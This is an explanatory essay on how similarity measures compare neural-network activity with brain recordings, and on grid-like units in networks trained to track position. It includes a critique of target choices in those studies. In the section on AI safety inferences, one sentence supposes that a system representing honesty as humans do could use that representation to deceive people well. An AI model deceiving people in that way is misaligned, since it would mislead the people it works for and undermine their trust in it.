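# What brain-like internal representations in AI systems do and do not imply

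## What counts as a brain-like representation

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Training changes the connections between these units until the network performs a task well. Neuroscientists have compared the internal activity of these networks with brain recordings for more than a decade, and they often find a resemblance. The activity of networks trained only to name objects in photographs predicts activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. Some networks trained to keep track of position contain units much like grid cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of the points of a hexagonal lattice covering the space it moves through.

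A brain match is a resemblance, by some stated measure, between a network's internal activity and brain recordings. What a match implies about an AI system depends a good deal on the measure, because the common measures compare different properties of the activity and each leaves out some information.

### Units, layers and recordings

Each artificial neuron, or unit, takes in numbers from other units, weights them, adds them up and passes on a single number, its activity. Engineers usually arrange units in layers. A photograph enters the first layer as pixel values, and each later layer computes on the output of the layer before it. The list of activities that a photograph produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the photograph. A layer of 4,096 units represents every image as 4,096 numbers. These numbers locate the image as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where researchers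 can check which images lie close together.

Researchers can read every unit of an artificial network, but their measurements of brains are much less complete. Electrodes can record the firing of individual neurons, but only a few of them. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites an estimate of 35 million neurons in the first visual area of the primate cortex alone, and puts the usual number of single-neuron recording sites at a few hundred across several visual areas. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but in less detail. It tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, called voxels, each of which contains a great many neurons. The signal may not follow neural firing directly, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) warns, and noise and coarse resolution can distort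 fine-grained codes.

To compare a brain with a network, researchers show both the same inputs and record their responses in two tables, each with one row per input. The columns are units in the network's table and neurons or voxels in the brain's, and nobody knows in advance which columns correspond, if any do.

### Matching units and predicting neurons

The simplest evidence is a single unit that behaves like a known type of neuron. Researchers plot the unit's response over many inputs (for a navigation network, a rate map of its activity at each location) and look for a profile known from the brain. This method ignores the network's other units, and the profile can depend on which inputs are tried. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review, describes neurons in the language model BERT that appeared to encode song titles on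 one set of texts and the dates of historical events on another.

Regression compares each recorded neuron with a weighted sum of network units rather than with a single unit. The researcher fits the weights to the neuron's responses to part of the inputs, say four fifths, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weighted sum is then used to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining fifth, and the correlation between predicted and actual responses is the neuron's score. The median score over all neurons is the layer's neural predictivity, which benchmarks often call a brain score.

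Because the weights can vary freely, a regression score depends little on how strongly the network carries a signal. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems, one with 99% of its neurons carrying signal A and 1% carrying signal B, and the other with the proportions reversed. Regression would score them as identical, although most of the activity in each serves a different purpose. Regression also tends to give higher scores to networks whose activity varies along many independent directions, whatever those directions represent.

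Han and colleagues tested how much a good score narrows down the possible models by putting a known network in the brain's place. They checked whether regression could pick out the right one of six architectures when the "recordings" came from a separately trained copy. The conditions were much easier than with a real brain, with no noise, 3,000 recorded units per layer, and the correct answer always among the candidates. Regression chose correctly for most layers but not for several, and one of the errors matters for neuroscience. Given activity from ResNet18, a network without recurrent connections, regression chose CORnet-S, which has them. Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early image classifier, predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. They take this to mean that the score stops distinguishing well between models beyond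 a certain point, rather than that AlexNet is an extremely good model of the monkey's visual cortex, and that seems right.

### Comparing similarities

Another approach, representational similarity analysis (RSA), tests whether two systems agree on which inputs are alike, without relating the columns of one dataset to those of the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe how Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's group used it in 2008 to compare monkeys with people. Both species looked at the same pictures of objects, and their activity was recorded in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, with electrodes in the monkeys and fMRI in the people. No electrode corresponds to any fMRI voxel, so the researchers worked with pairs of pictures. For each pair, they calculated how much the two activity patterns differed (one minus their correlation) within each species. They then computed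 the rank correlation between the monkey and human lists of differences.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, rests on the same idea. Let X and Y be the two activity tables, with the average of each column subtracted. Then, in its common linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

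where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the points, or scaling everything up by one factor, leaves CKA unchanged; stretching some directions more than others changes it.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a looser measure. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in system A that are also among its k nearest in system B, averaged over all inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) turned to it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* after CKA showed only a very weak trend between models. They argue that there is little need for two models to agree on the exact distance between, say, an orange and Bill Gates. But the measure does not capture the order of the neighbours, their distances, or anything outside the k closest.

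The invented numbers below use four inputs to show how these measures can give different results. System A has two units, one that responds to animals (A1) and one that responds to size (A2). System B has four units, each of which responds most strongly to one particular input.

| Input | A1, A2 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4, 1 | 5, 1, 0, 0 | wolf | wolf |
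| wolf | 4, 3 | 1, 5, 0, 0 | dog | dog |
| car | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 5, 1 | truck | truck |
| truck | 0, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 5 | car | car |

In A, the dog is 2 away from the wolf, 4 from the car and about 4.5 from the truck. In B, it is about 5.7 from the wolf and 7.2 from either vehicle. With k = 1, the neighbour sets agree for all four inputs, so the score is a perfect 1. Yet no unit in A matches any unit in B. A1 responds equally to dog and wolf, while its closest counterparts in B respond five times as strongly to one member of a pair as to the other, and no correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B exceeds 0.73 in size. CKA is 0.91. A regression from B's units to A's fits perfectly, but four independent units can reproduce any four numbers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this problem arises more generally for measures unaffected by invertible linear transformations, and it is why predictivity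 scores need held-out data. The perfect neighbour score is also somewhat suspect, since unrelated systems would share a nearest neighbour here a third of the time by chance.

All these similarity measures give most weight to the features that account for the most variance in activity, which may not be the features that matter most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned two independent yes-or-no classifications, one easy and one hard, and answered both perfectly on new data. Just before the output, the easy classification accounted for over half the variance in the network's activity and the hard one for about 5%. Although the network did both tasks equally well, by RSA it was very similar to networks that did only the easy task and very unlike networks that did only the hard one.

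### Removing units

Pruning, also called ablation, is the only one of the four kinds of evidence that involves changing the network. The researcher removes units or connections and measures how far performance falls. If a network tracks position just as well without its grid-like units, those units were not responsible for the tracking, however clear the grid patterns in their rate maps. Lampinen and colleagues call activity a "representation" only if an observer can reliably read the information from it and altering it changes behaviour in the expected way.

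Pruning also has limits. Researchers generally use the measures above to choose what to remove, so they never test signals that those measures overlook. Lampinen and colleagues add that, in causal interventions generally, a strong intervention on one feature can mask the contribution of others and lead the experimenter to mistake one mechanism among several for the only one. Pruning an artificial network also doesn't show whether the brain depends on its own version of the same cells.

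### Four things two systems might share

A rat and a delivery robot that can both track their location in a building might have any of the following in common.

- Information: from the activity inside either one, an observer can work out its location.
- Geometry: in both, places that are close together produce similar activity.
- Mechanism: both arrive at their location in the same way, for instance by adding up their own movements in the same kind of circuit.
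- Objective: both use their location for the same end.

Regression mostly tests for information, and only for information that a weighted sum can extract. RSA, CKA and nearest neighbours compare geometry. Pruning provides evidence about mechanism, but only in the network. A single-unit resemblance is suggestive but inconclusive evidence about geometry or mechanism. None of these four kinds of evidence reveals much about objectives.

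Two systems can carry the same information in different geometries, as the 99% and 1% systems show. Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme case in homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while they remain encrypted. Each step preserves the information and the result is correct, but the activity has no arrangement that an outsider could read. Trained networks are rarely this extreme. Still, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical study of simple linear networks, found that representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores varied unpredictably between networks computing the same function, unless a further constraint forced them into one geometry.

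People take the step from geometry to mechanism most readily, and one experiment tests it directly. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an added training pressure for units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both groups. The CKA between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as among the ordinary networks, and RSA did not separate the two groups either. Yet their internal organisation differed considerably. In one layer, the tendency of units with the same favourite digit to connect to each other rose from 0.28 to 0.50 on the scale used. Behaviour also differed once the digits were blurry enough, with the ordinary networks getting 32% right and the specialised ones 28%. That gap is small, and digit recognition is a toy problem,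 but the experiment deliberately changed the internal organisation without changing the standard scores. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument, that RSA leaves open whether a vision network works by the same mechanism as the brain.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that two representations whose similarity approached 1 almost always supported equally accurate answers. A nearly perfect geometric match is therefore good evidence that the same information can be read from both, at least on the inputs tested. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence of similar geometry, because it was also common at low similarity.

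Similar mechanisms do not logically imply similar objectives, and a better measure of similarity would not change that. A rat looking for food and a robot looking for a charging point could have identical circuits for representing position. Muttenthaler and colleagues make a related point about behaviour, which depends on both the representation and the mapping from representation to output. Systems that agree early in processing can therefore diverge later and behave differently.

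### Three inferences from a brain match

People who hope that brain-like AI will be safer tend to draw one or more of three conclusions when an AI system's representations match the brain's. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might help make AI safer, contains some version of each.

A brain-like representation could make an AI system easier to interpret. Neuroscientists have spent decades working out what particular cells do, and their explanations might carry over to a network with matching units. This would require, first, that particular parts of the network correspond to particular parts of the brain, which an overall similarity score does not show. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) observes that most similarity methods measure how alike two models are without showing what they have in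 common. Second, somebody must understand the relevant part of the brain, because matching a network to a poorly understood area of cortex explains neither. Third, the network must use the matching part for the same job, which is a claim about mechanism.

Another inference is that a system with brain-like representations is easier to predict. Mineault and colleagues hope for AI with a "familiar human-like intelligence", which people already have experience dealing with. This requires the match to hold beyond the inputs that produced it, but *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a CKA score normally shows a match only on the inputs sampled. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe how a match can fail on other inputs. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can look well matched to people who rely on shape, until both are shown a picture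 in which the two conflict. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* reports that high RSA scores are easy to obtain, and contrasts them with the failure of deep neural networks to reproduce the results of most psychology experiments on vision. The inference would hold if networks with a better brain match predicted human responses, including mistakes, on unfamiliar inputs, and did so better than equally capable networks with a worse match.

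The most ambitious conclusion is that the system is more likely to have humanlike values, where values means what its choices favour. Muttenthaler and colleagues cautiously suggest that giving models a more human representational structure could help align their values, or at least prepare them for more targeted methods. This requires a shared objective, which the usual measures don't test. A system that represents honesty just as people do could use that representation to be honest or to deceive them well. The conclusion's appeal also depends on the premise that resembling humans is desirable, which Mineault and colleagues accept only with conditions. They point to war, bias and favouritism, and propose copying only selected human traits. Even then, the evidence would have to come from comparing the choices of systems that differ in how well they match the brain and in as little else as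 possible.

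## Grid cells in networks trained to track position

A grid cell's firing pattern is regular enough to recognise at a glance, and it seems unlikely to turn up in an artificial network by accident. Between 2018 and 2023, three research groups reported grid-like units in networks they had trained to track position. The groups found different kinds of lattice, and the third worked out why.

### Grid cells in the brain

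Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and their students discovered grid cells in rats in 2005. The cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, one synapse away from the hippocampus, and researchers have since reported them in mice, bats, monkeys and humans. A grid cell fires when the animal is in any of several small patches of floor, called firing fields, which form a hexagonal lattice. *Correlations and Functional Connections in a Population of Grid Cells* notes that the fields stay in place when external landmarks are absent. This fits the idea that the cells help an animal work out its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration.

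Grids differ in spacing (the distance between neighbouring fields), orientation and phase (where the lattice sits relative to a fixed point). Cells close together in the brain tend to share a spacing and an orientation, while their phases vary. The spacing grows from about 30 cm at the top of the entorhinal cortex to about 3 m at the bottom, according to *An isomorphic mapping hypothesis of the grid representation*, and it grows in steps rather than smoothly. The cells at each step form a module. A single module cannot distinguish two places exactly one spacing apart, but several modules together can. Along a straight line, for example, the combined pattern of two grids with spacings of 50 cm and 70 cm repeats only every 3.5 m.

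In the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex, grid cells often fire only when the rat is also facing a particular direction, as *Linking Cellular Mechanisms to Behavior* describes. Neuroscientists call these conjunctive cells. The region also contains border cells, which fire along walls, head-direction cells, which fire for one heading wherever the animal is, and many cells with irregular spatial patterns. Grid cells are a minority of the region's cells. For *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded from thousands of neurons in and around the rat entorhinal cortex, and grid cells made up 8% to 26% of them, depending on the session.

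### Networks wired by hand

Theorists built networks that had grid cells by design long before anyone trained a network to produce them. In these continuous attractor models, the neurons lie on an imaginary sheet. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away, which makes activity settle into evenly spaced bumps in a hexagonal pattern. The bumps stay in place while the simulated animal stands still, so the network retains the animal's position. Some neurons respond to movement in one direction and send their connections slightly off-centre in the corresponding direction on the sheet. When the animal walks north, the "north" neurons become more active and shift the bumps in that direction. Each neuron fires whenever a bump passes over it, so its rate map shows a hexagonal lattice on the floor of the room.

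Conjunctive cells are natural candidates for the neurons that do the pushing. In *The Preferred Directions of Conjunctive Grid X Head Direction Cells*, Keinath (2016) used one such model to predict that the cells' preferred directions should be evenly spaced to limit drift. In the recordings, the preferred directions tended to be spaced in steps of 36°, consistent with the prediction.

The attractor models also predict a shape for the activity of a whole module. Once the bumps have moved by one full spacing, the network returns to its original state. This happens along two independent directions, so the possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner and colleagues found this torus in all six modules they examined while rats foraged in an open box. They also found it in five modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when no walls or landmarks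 could guide the activity. This is good evidence that connections within the brain's grid system maintain the pattern, as they do in the models.

These models do not explain why brains would have grid cells at all. The modellers chose the connections to produce hexagons, so the hexagons cannot show that a hexagonal code is the best solution to anything. Training a network can avoid this problem, because the researcher specifies a task and an optimisation procedure finds the connections.

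### How the training works

The studies follow much the same procedure.

1. A program generates random walks through a simulated arena, usually a square about 2.2 m wide, with a motion pattern similar to a foraging rat's.
2. At each time step the network receives the simulated animal's velocity, but not its position.
3. A recurrent layer, whose units feed back into one another, combines the velocity with its own previous activity. In the simplest version, r(t+1) = f(J·r(t) + M·v(t)), where r is the list of unit activities, v the velocity, J and M tables of connection strengths, and f a fixed function applied to each unit.
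4. A weighted sum of the activities gives the output, which the training procedure compares with a readout target. The target may be the true coordinates, or the activity that a set of simulated place cells would have at the true position. (A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires in one or a few locations.)
5. The procedure adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.
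6. After training, the researchers divide the arena into small squares and average each unit's activity over all visits to each square. The result is the unit's rate map.

Researchers look for grids only in the last step. To measure how hexagonal a rate map is, they compute its autocorrelogram, a picture of how well the map matches shifted copies of itself. They then rotate this picture and correlate it with the unrotated version. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after turns of 60° and 120°, but not after turns of 30°, 90° or 150°. The grid score is the lower of the correlations at the first two angles minus the highest of those at the other three. A square lattice matches itself at 90°, so it gets a low score.

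### Square lattices from coordinates

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrent units to output an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and heading. They describe their study as the first to find grid-like responses in a network trained to navigate.

The grid-like units had square or rectangular lattices in a square arena and lattices closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Other units responded to walls, parallel bands across the floor, speed or heading, and Cueva and Wei matched each type to cells known from the entorhinal cortex. Wall-related units appeared earlier in training than grid-like units, roughly the order in which the two types mature in young rats.

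The grids depended on the training setup as well as the task. They appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise to the units, set the speed to zero for much of the time so that the network had to hold its position in memory, and penalised high activity as a stand-in for the energy neurons use to fire.

Cueva and Wei acknowledged several mismatches with the brain. Rats have hexagonal grids even in square boxes, where the network developed square ones. The network's grids also had only a few fields each and lacked the range of spacings found in the brain's modules. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats have experienced rooms of many shapes, and that rats raised in a single square enclosure might have square grids. Raising rats this way would be a worthwhile experiment, but the suggestion doesn't remove the discrepancy.

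### An agent with grid-like units

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018), a study led from the AI company DeepMind, used a more elaborate network. Its recurrent part was a 128-unit LSTM (long short-term memory), which has internal gates that control what it stores and forgets. The LSTM fed a layer of 512 linear units, which fed the outputs. The network was trained to match the activities of 256 simulated place cells and 12 head-direction cells. During training, the researchers applied dropout to the linear layer, silencing a random half of its units at each time step.

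The trained network tracked position with an average error of 16 cm after 15 seconds, compared with 91 cm before training. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25%) passed the threshold for grid-like activity. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before, which is within the range known from rodents. About 10% of the units resembled head-direction cells and 9% resembled border cells, and 14 of the grid-like units were also tuned to heading. Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times and found grid-like units every time, at an average of 23%, but none appeared without dropout or similar regularisation.

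They then built the network into an agent that learned by trial and error to find goals in virtual mazes. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the system stored the linear layer's activity at that spot. On later attempts, a second recurrent network received both the stored and current activity and chose the agent's movements. The idea came from the theory of vector-based navigation, which holds that an animal compares the grid codes for its present location and its goal to get the direct distance and direction between them. In one test, the researchers replaced the stored goal code with the code for a random location, and the agent went straight there and circled the spot.

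Banino and colleagues report that the grid agent averaged 346.5 points in a multi-room maze, where each visit to the goal earned 10 points. A comparison agent that used place-cell activity instead averaged 258.8, a standard agent with neither averaged 137, and a professional game player averaged 261. When doors opened and closed at random, the scores were 284 for the grid agent, 91 for the place-cell agent, 49 for the standard agent and 240.5 for the player. The player had only ten practice episodes, while the agents had a billion steps of training, so little can be concluded from comparing their scores with the player's. The grid agent also took newly opened shortcuts, and it did much better than the other two agents in a maze larger than any it had trained in.

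These results show that the activity of the linear layer was useful for navigation. They are weaker evidence about grid cells in particular, because most of the layer's units were not grid-like. In the agent tested in an open square arena, 21% of the units were grid-like. The researchers tried to isolate their contribution by silencing them, which lowered the score somewhat more than silencing random units did.

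### Hexagonal lattices from nonnegative activity

A group at Stanford University asked why one network had square grids and another had apparently hexagonal ones. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) and the longer *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) reported experiments on three architectures: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM network like DeepMind's, and a one-layer network that received place-cell activity directly and did no path integration.

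All three architectures developed square grids when the target place-cell activity was a broad bump around each cell's preferred location. When the targets had a centre-surround profile, a positive peak surrounded by a negative ring, the rate maps became irregular and blotchy in all three. When the researchers also required the units' activity, or in the one-layer network its connections, to be zero or positive, as neurons' firing rates are, all three developed regular hexagonal grids. In the recurrent network, this only required replacing a function that can output negative numbers (tanh) with one that sets them to zero (ReLU).

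| Study | Network | Readout target | Added conditions | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | 100 recurrent units | x and y coordinates | noise, activity cost | square in square arenas |
| Banino and colleagues | 128-unit LSTM, then 512 linear units | place and head-direction cells | dropout | reported as hexagonal |
| Sorscher and colleagues | 4,096 recurrent units | centre-surround place cells | nonnegative activity, penalty on large weights | hexagonal |

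Sorscher and colleagues also re-examined the DeepMind network and concluded that its units were no more grid-like than chance would produce. They compared the units with random maps, made by filtering noise to leave only slow variations across the arena, and found that the units' grid scores were no higher. Banino and colleagues had instead cut each unit's rate map into its separate fields, moved the fields to random positions, and counted the unit as grid-like if it scored higher than 95% of the shuffled maps. Smooth noise is arguably the fairer comparison, because a network that tracks position will tend to have smooth rate maps, and a smooth map with a handful of bumps will sometimes look hexagonal. If so, the 25% figure mostly reflects the benchmark. This would not change the agent's scores in the mazes, but it would make them harder to attribute to grid cells.

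The second problem was that the DeepMind network generalised poorly beyond its arena. When Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk through the gap, the activity of the network's units usually froze at its boundary values, whereas real grid cells keep firing in new space. In the Stanford group's own network, a small penalty on large recurrent connections was enough for path integration to continue well beyond the walls. Requiring activity to be nonnegative made little difference to accuracy inside the arena, but it produced the hexagonal firing patterns. The hexagonal patterns and the ability to generalise therefore had largely separate causes.

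The trained network resembled the brain in more than its rate maps. The Stanford group used a method similar to Gardner and colleagues' and found a torus in the network's activity. Individual connections looked disorderly, but when the group arranged the units on a sheet by phase and averaged over all of them, they found that units excited near neighbours and inhibited distant ones, as in the hand-built models. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than hexagonal rate maps alone, at least between the trained network and the attractor models.

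Sorscher and colleagues also tested neural predictivity, using the rate maps of 778 neurons from the rat entorhinal cortex. Their trained network predicted the maps almost as well as neurons from another rat did, and much better than a set of perfect hexagonal grids. The DeepMind network did about as well, and so did a set of random maps that shared only the average and the spatial correlations of the real recordings. A high score therefore does not show that a network shares more with the entorhinal cortex than those simple statistics. The test also failed to distinguish between two networks whose most grid-like units look quite different.

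### Why waves, and why hexagons

The Stanford group's explanation starts from a problem that all the place-cell networks have to solve. The last layer before the output must have rate maps that can be combined in a weighted sum to reproduce the targets.

Let P be a table with a row for each location in the arena and a column for each simulated place cell. Let g be the rate map of a single unit, written as a list of its activities at all the locations and scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The map that helps most in reproducing P is the one that maximises

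gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ.

Σ is the correlation matrix of the targets. Its entry for two locations is large when the place cells respond similarly at both, and negative when cells that are active at one tend to be suppressed at the other. The best g is the top eigenvector of Σ, which is the one with the largest eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector by Σ only scales it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

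If the place cells cover the arena evenly, the similarity of two locations depends only on their relative position. The eigenvectors of the matrix of these similarities closely approximate plane waves, which are regular stripes of high and low activity across the floor. Each wave has a wavevector k, which gives the direction and frequency of the stripes. The wave's eigenvalue is the strength of that frequency in a single place cell's response profile. If the profile is circular, the eigenvalue does not depend on direction, so the wavevectors with the largest eigenvalue form a ring around the origin when plotted as points on a plane.

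The shape of the targets sets the size of the ring. A broad bump is made up mostly of slow waves, so the ring is small. Only certain waves fit into a square box, and the slowest of them run parallel to its walls, at 90° to each other. Adding two such waves gives a square lattice, which accounts for the square grids in the group's own simulations. It explains Cueva and Wei's result less directly, because the Stanford group used place cells as targets where Cueva and Wei used coordinates. A centre-surround profile suppresses the slowest waves and favours an intermediate frequency, so the ring is larger. Many waves then lie close to it, and any mixture of them reproduces the targets equally well, which produces the blotchy maps. Sorscher and colleagues got similar maps with the very narrow place cells of the DeepMind study, and they point out that such a mixture can occasionally be hexagonal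 by chance.

Nonnegativity breaks the tie. The theory represents it as a penalty on negative values of g and approximates the penalty by terms in g, g² and g³. The first two don't affect which pattern wins. The cubic term favours maps with a high average of g³, which means maps with tall peaks and shallow troughs. When waves are added together and cubed, the result averages to zero unless the mixture contains three wavevectors that sum to zero,

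k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0.

Three arrows of equal length can only do this if they form an equilateral triangle, in which case the stripes cross at 60°. The winning map is

g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x),

up to its position and overall scale. It rises to 3 at the points of a hexagonal lattice and never falls below −1.5. Two waves at right angles range from 2 to −2, so their troughs are as deep as their peaks are high. After scaling both maps to the same overall strength, the average of g³ is about 0.82 for the hexagonal map and zero for the square one. Neuroscientists had long used the same sum of three waves to describe an idealised grid cell, as *Hexagons all the way down* still does.

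Any response function that treats positive and negative activity differently enough to produce a cubic term should favour hexagons. Preventing firing rates from going below zero is one way to do this. Functions that treat positive and negative activity symmetrically gave square grids in simulation. The mathematical argument covers a single unit and a weak cubic term. With many units, waves from several neighbouring rings also contribute and other combinations become possible, though many of the simulated maps were still hexagonal, at several spacings.

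In one simulation, the grid spacings fell into clusters that differed by a factor of about 1.4, which resembles the pattern in the brain's grid modules. Sorscher and colleagues traced this ratio to the square shape of the simulated environment. The lowest-frequency waves that fit into a square have frequencies in the proportions 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8, and the first three are separated by factors of √2, or about 1.4. The researchers do not offer this as an explanation of the brain's modules.

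The theory also connects trained networks with hand-built ones. Training moves a rate map towards the best solution in steps that have almost the same mathematical form as the moment-to-moment activity of an attractor model, with the correlation matrix of the targets in place of the connections between neurons. The designer of a trained network puts a centre-surround profile into the targets instead of into the wiring, as in the older models. This is one reason critics later accused modellers of choosing targets that would produce grids.

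### What the authors concluded about the brain

Cueva and Wei took their results as strong evidence that the entorhinal cortex encodes position efficiently, given that its neurons are noisy, their activity uses energy, and their connections are mostly recurrent. On this view, grid cells exist because they are a natural solution to path integration. The square lattices count against the stronger claim that path integration alone produces the grids found in animals.

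Banino and colleagues also argued that grid cells give an animal a metric for space, which it can use to calculate direct routes, and they presented the agent's performance as support for that theory. They were more careful about development, noting that their experiments were not designed to show how grid cells form in the brain, since the training method is not biologically realistic. In an accompanying article, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Kumaran and colleagues added that the extensive earlier research on grid cells made the agent considerably easier to interpret, because it gave them clues about what to look for. Those clues helped them find signals for the distance and direction of the goal, but knowing what to look for can also lead researchers to see grid cells in maps that score no better than filtered noise.

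The Stanford group drew the most general conclusion, and the one that depends least on navigation. They concluded that any network will tend to develop hexagonal grids if it must produce centre-surround place-cell activity from a layer of nonnegative units while keeping total activity low. The targets need not be place cells, as long as they have the same spatial correlations, and the same should hold for other continuous quantities, such as the pitch and volume of a sound. Sorscher and colleagues state that having grid cells does not imply path integration, since the one-layer network had hexagonal grids but did not integrate paths. They regard the exact relation between grid cells and path integration in animals as an open question, partly because it is hard to disturb grid cells experimentally without also disturbing neighbouring cells.

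## Whether the grid cells were built in by design

According to the Stanford group's theory, the shape of the readout target determines which lattice a network develops. If so, researchers who choose the target are also choosing the lattice, even if they don't mean to. Finding grid cells in the trained network would then be weaker evidence about navigation than it first seemed.

The claim that path integration (tracking position) alone produces grid-like units in a trained network is easily confused with the claim that it does so in combination with certain stated constraints, such as nonnegative activity and a particular kind of target. If the first claim were true, grid cells in a network would be strong evidence about what grid cells are for. The second claim can also be informative, but how informative depends on whether the brain is under the same constraints.

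### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, put the first claim to the test. They asked how likely a network is to develop grid cells if all we know is that it learned to path integrate, and they trained more than 11,000 networks to find out, building on the earlier groups' published code. (Fiete had helped to develop the hand-built attractor models, so the critics had a rival account of their own.) They kept the usual task and the 2.2 m arena, and varied much of the rest:

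- the recurrent architecture, which was either a simple recurrent network or one of three gated types, including the LSTM
- the function that each unit applies to its input (sigmoid, tanh, ReLU or linear)
- the readout target, and the error measure that goes with it
- the optimiser, starting weights, dropout, penalties on large weights and random seed

When the target consisted of place-cell-like bumps, they also varied the bumps' width, the size of any negative surround, the number of bumps per cell, and whether all cells had bumps of the same width.

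Testing every combination would have taken too much computing, so Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those already known to produce grids. This choice favoured the claim they were testing, which makes the failures more convincing. The overall share of networks with grids has no natural interpretation because it depends on which settings were sampled, so the breakdown by target is more useful.

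A network passed the path integration test if its position error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one of its units had a grid score above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the main comparison. Requiring only one unit is very lenient, and some units scored too high because their maps had the right symmetry but no repeating pattern. The count of networks with grid cells is therefore an upper limit. Most networks learned to path integrate whatever the target, but few had even one candidate grid cell.

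| Readout target | What the network must output | Lattices found |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | none |
| Polar | distance and angle | none |
| Gaussian | a bump of activity for each simulated place cell | none |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | a narrow bump minus a wide one of the same height | none |
| Difference of Gaussians, adjusted heights | the same, with the two heights varied | rare |
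| Difference of softmaxes | a narrow bump minus a wide one, each rescaled across all cells | yes, at suitable widths |

The null result in the first row shows that learning to output coordinates is not enough to produce a lattice. Cueva and Wei did get square lattices from coordinates, but they needed noise in the units and a penalty on activity, and Schaeffer and colleagues list neither in their main account of the search. So the null result does not show that Cueva and Wei's lattices were an illusion.

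### Why the shape of the target matters

The last three rows of the table differ only in how the narrow and wide bumps are scaled. Three papers from the Stanford group (2019 to 2021) described their target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the accompanying code computed a difference of softmaxes. A softmax divides each cell's value by the total over all cells, so at every location the narrow bumps add up to one, as do the wide bumps. If the cells cover the arena evenly, each cell's narrow and wide bumps then have equal volume, and the wide one is much lower. When Sorscher and colleagues published a version of the theory in *Neuron* in 2023, they did give the softmax formula in the methods.

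A short calculation shows why this matters. It is an illustration using the Stanford group's theory, and neither group published it in this form. In that theory, the pattern that wins is the one whose frequency is strongest in the target. Suppose that the centre of the target has a width (standard deviation) of 0.12 m and the surround a width of 0.24 m. In two dimensions, a Gaussian of height h and width σ contains a wave of frequency k, in radians per metre, with a strength proportional to

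hσ² · exp(−σ²k²/2).

The factor hσ² is proportional to the bump's volume. If the two bumps have equal volume, it is the same for both and can be set to 1. Writing u for (0.12k)², the strength of each frequency in the target is then

F(u) = exp(−u/2) − exp(−2u).

The two terms cancel at zero frequency, which corresponds to uniform activity, and both vanish at very high frequencies. The peak lies in between, where exp(3u/2) = 4, so u is about 0.92 and k is about 8.0 radians per metre. Three waves of this frequency crossing at 60° form a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of 4π/(√3·k), or about 0.9 m.

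If the two bumps have equal height instead, the surround has four times the volume of the centre, because it is twice as wide in both directions. The formula becomes F(u) = exp(−u/2) − 4exp(−2u). The power of a frequency is the square of F, so zero frequency now has the most power.

| | Equal volume | Equal height |
|---|---|---|
| Power at zero frequency | 0 | 9 |
| Greatest power at any other frequency | 0.22, at 8.0 radians per metre | 0.09, at 11.3 radians per metre |
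| Expected pattern | lattice with a spacing of about 0.9 m | uniform activity, no lattice |

With equal heights, uniform activity has about a hundred times the power of any wave. The equal-height formula is also an odd description of a place cell, because the cell's response would be zero at its centre and negative everywhere else. The formula is therefore probably a mistake in the write-up rather than a deliberate choice. Still, rebuilding the network from the description would not have produced grids, because none appeared when Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on equal-height targets.

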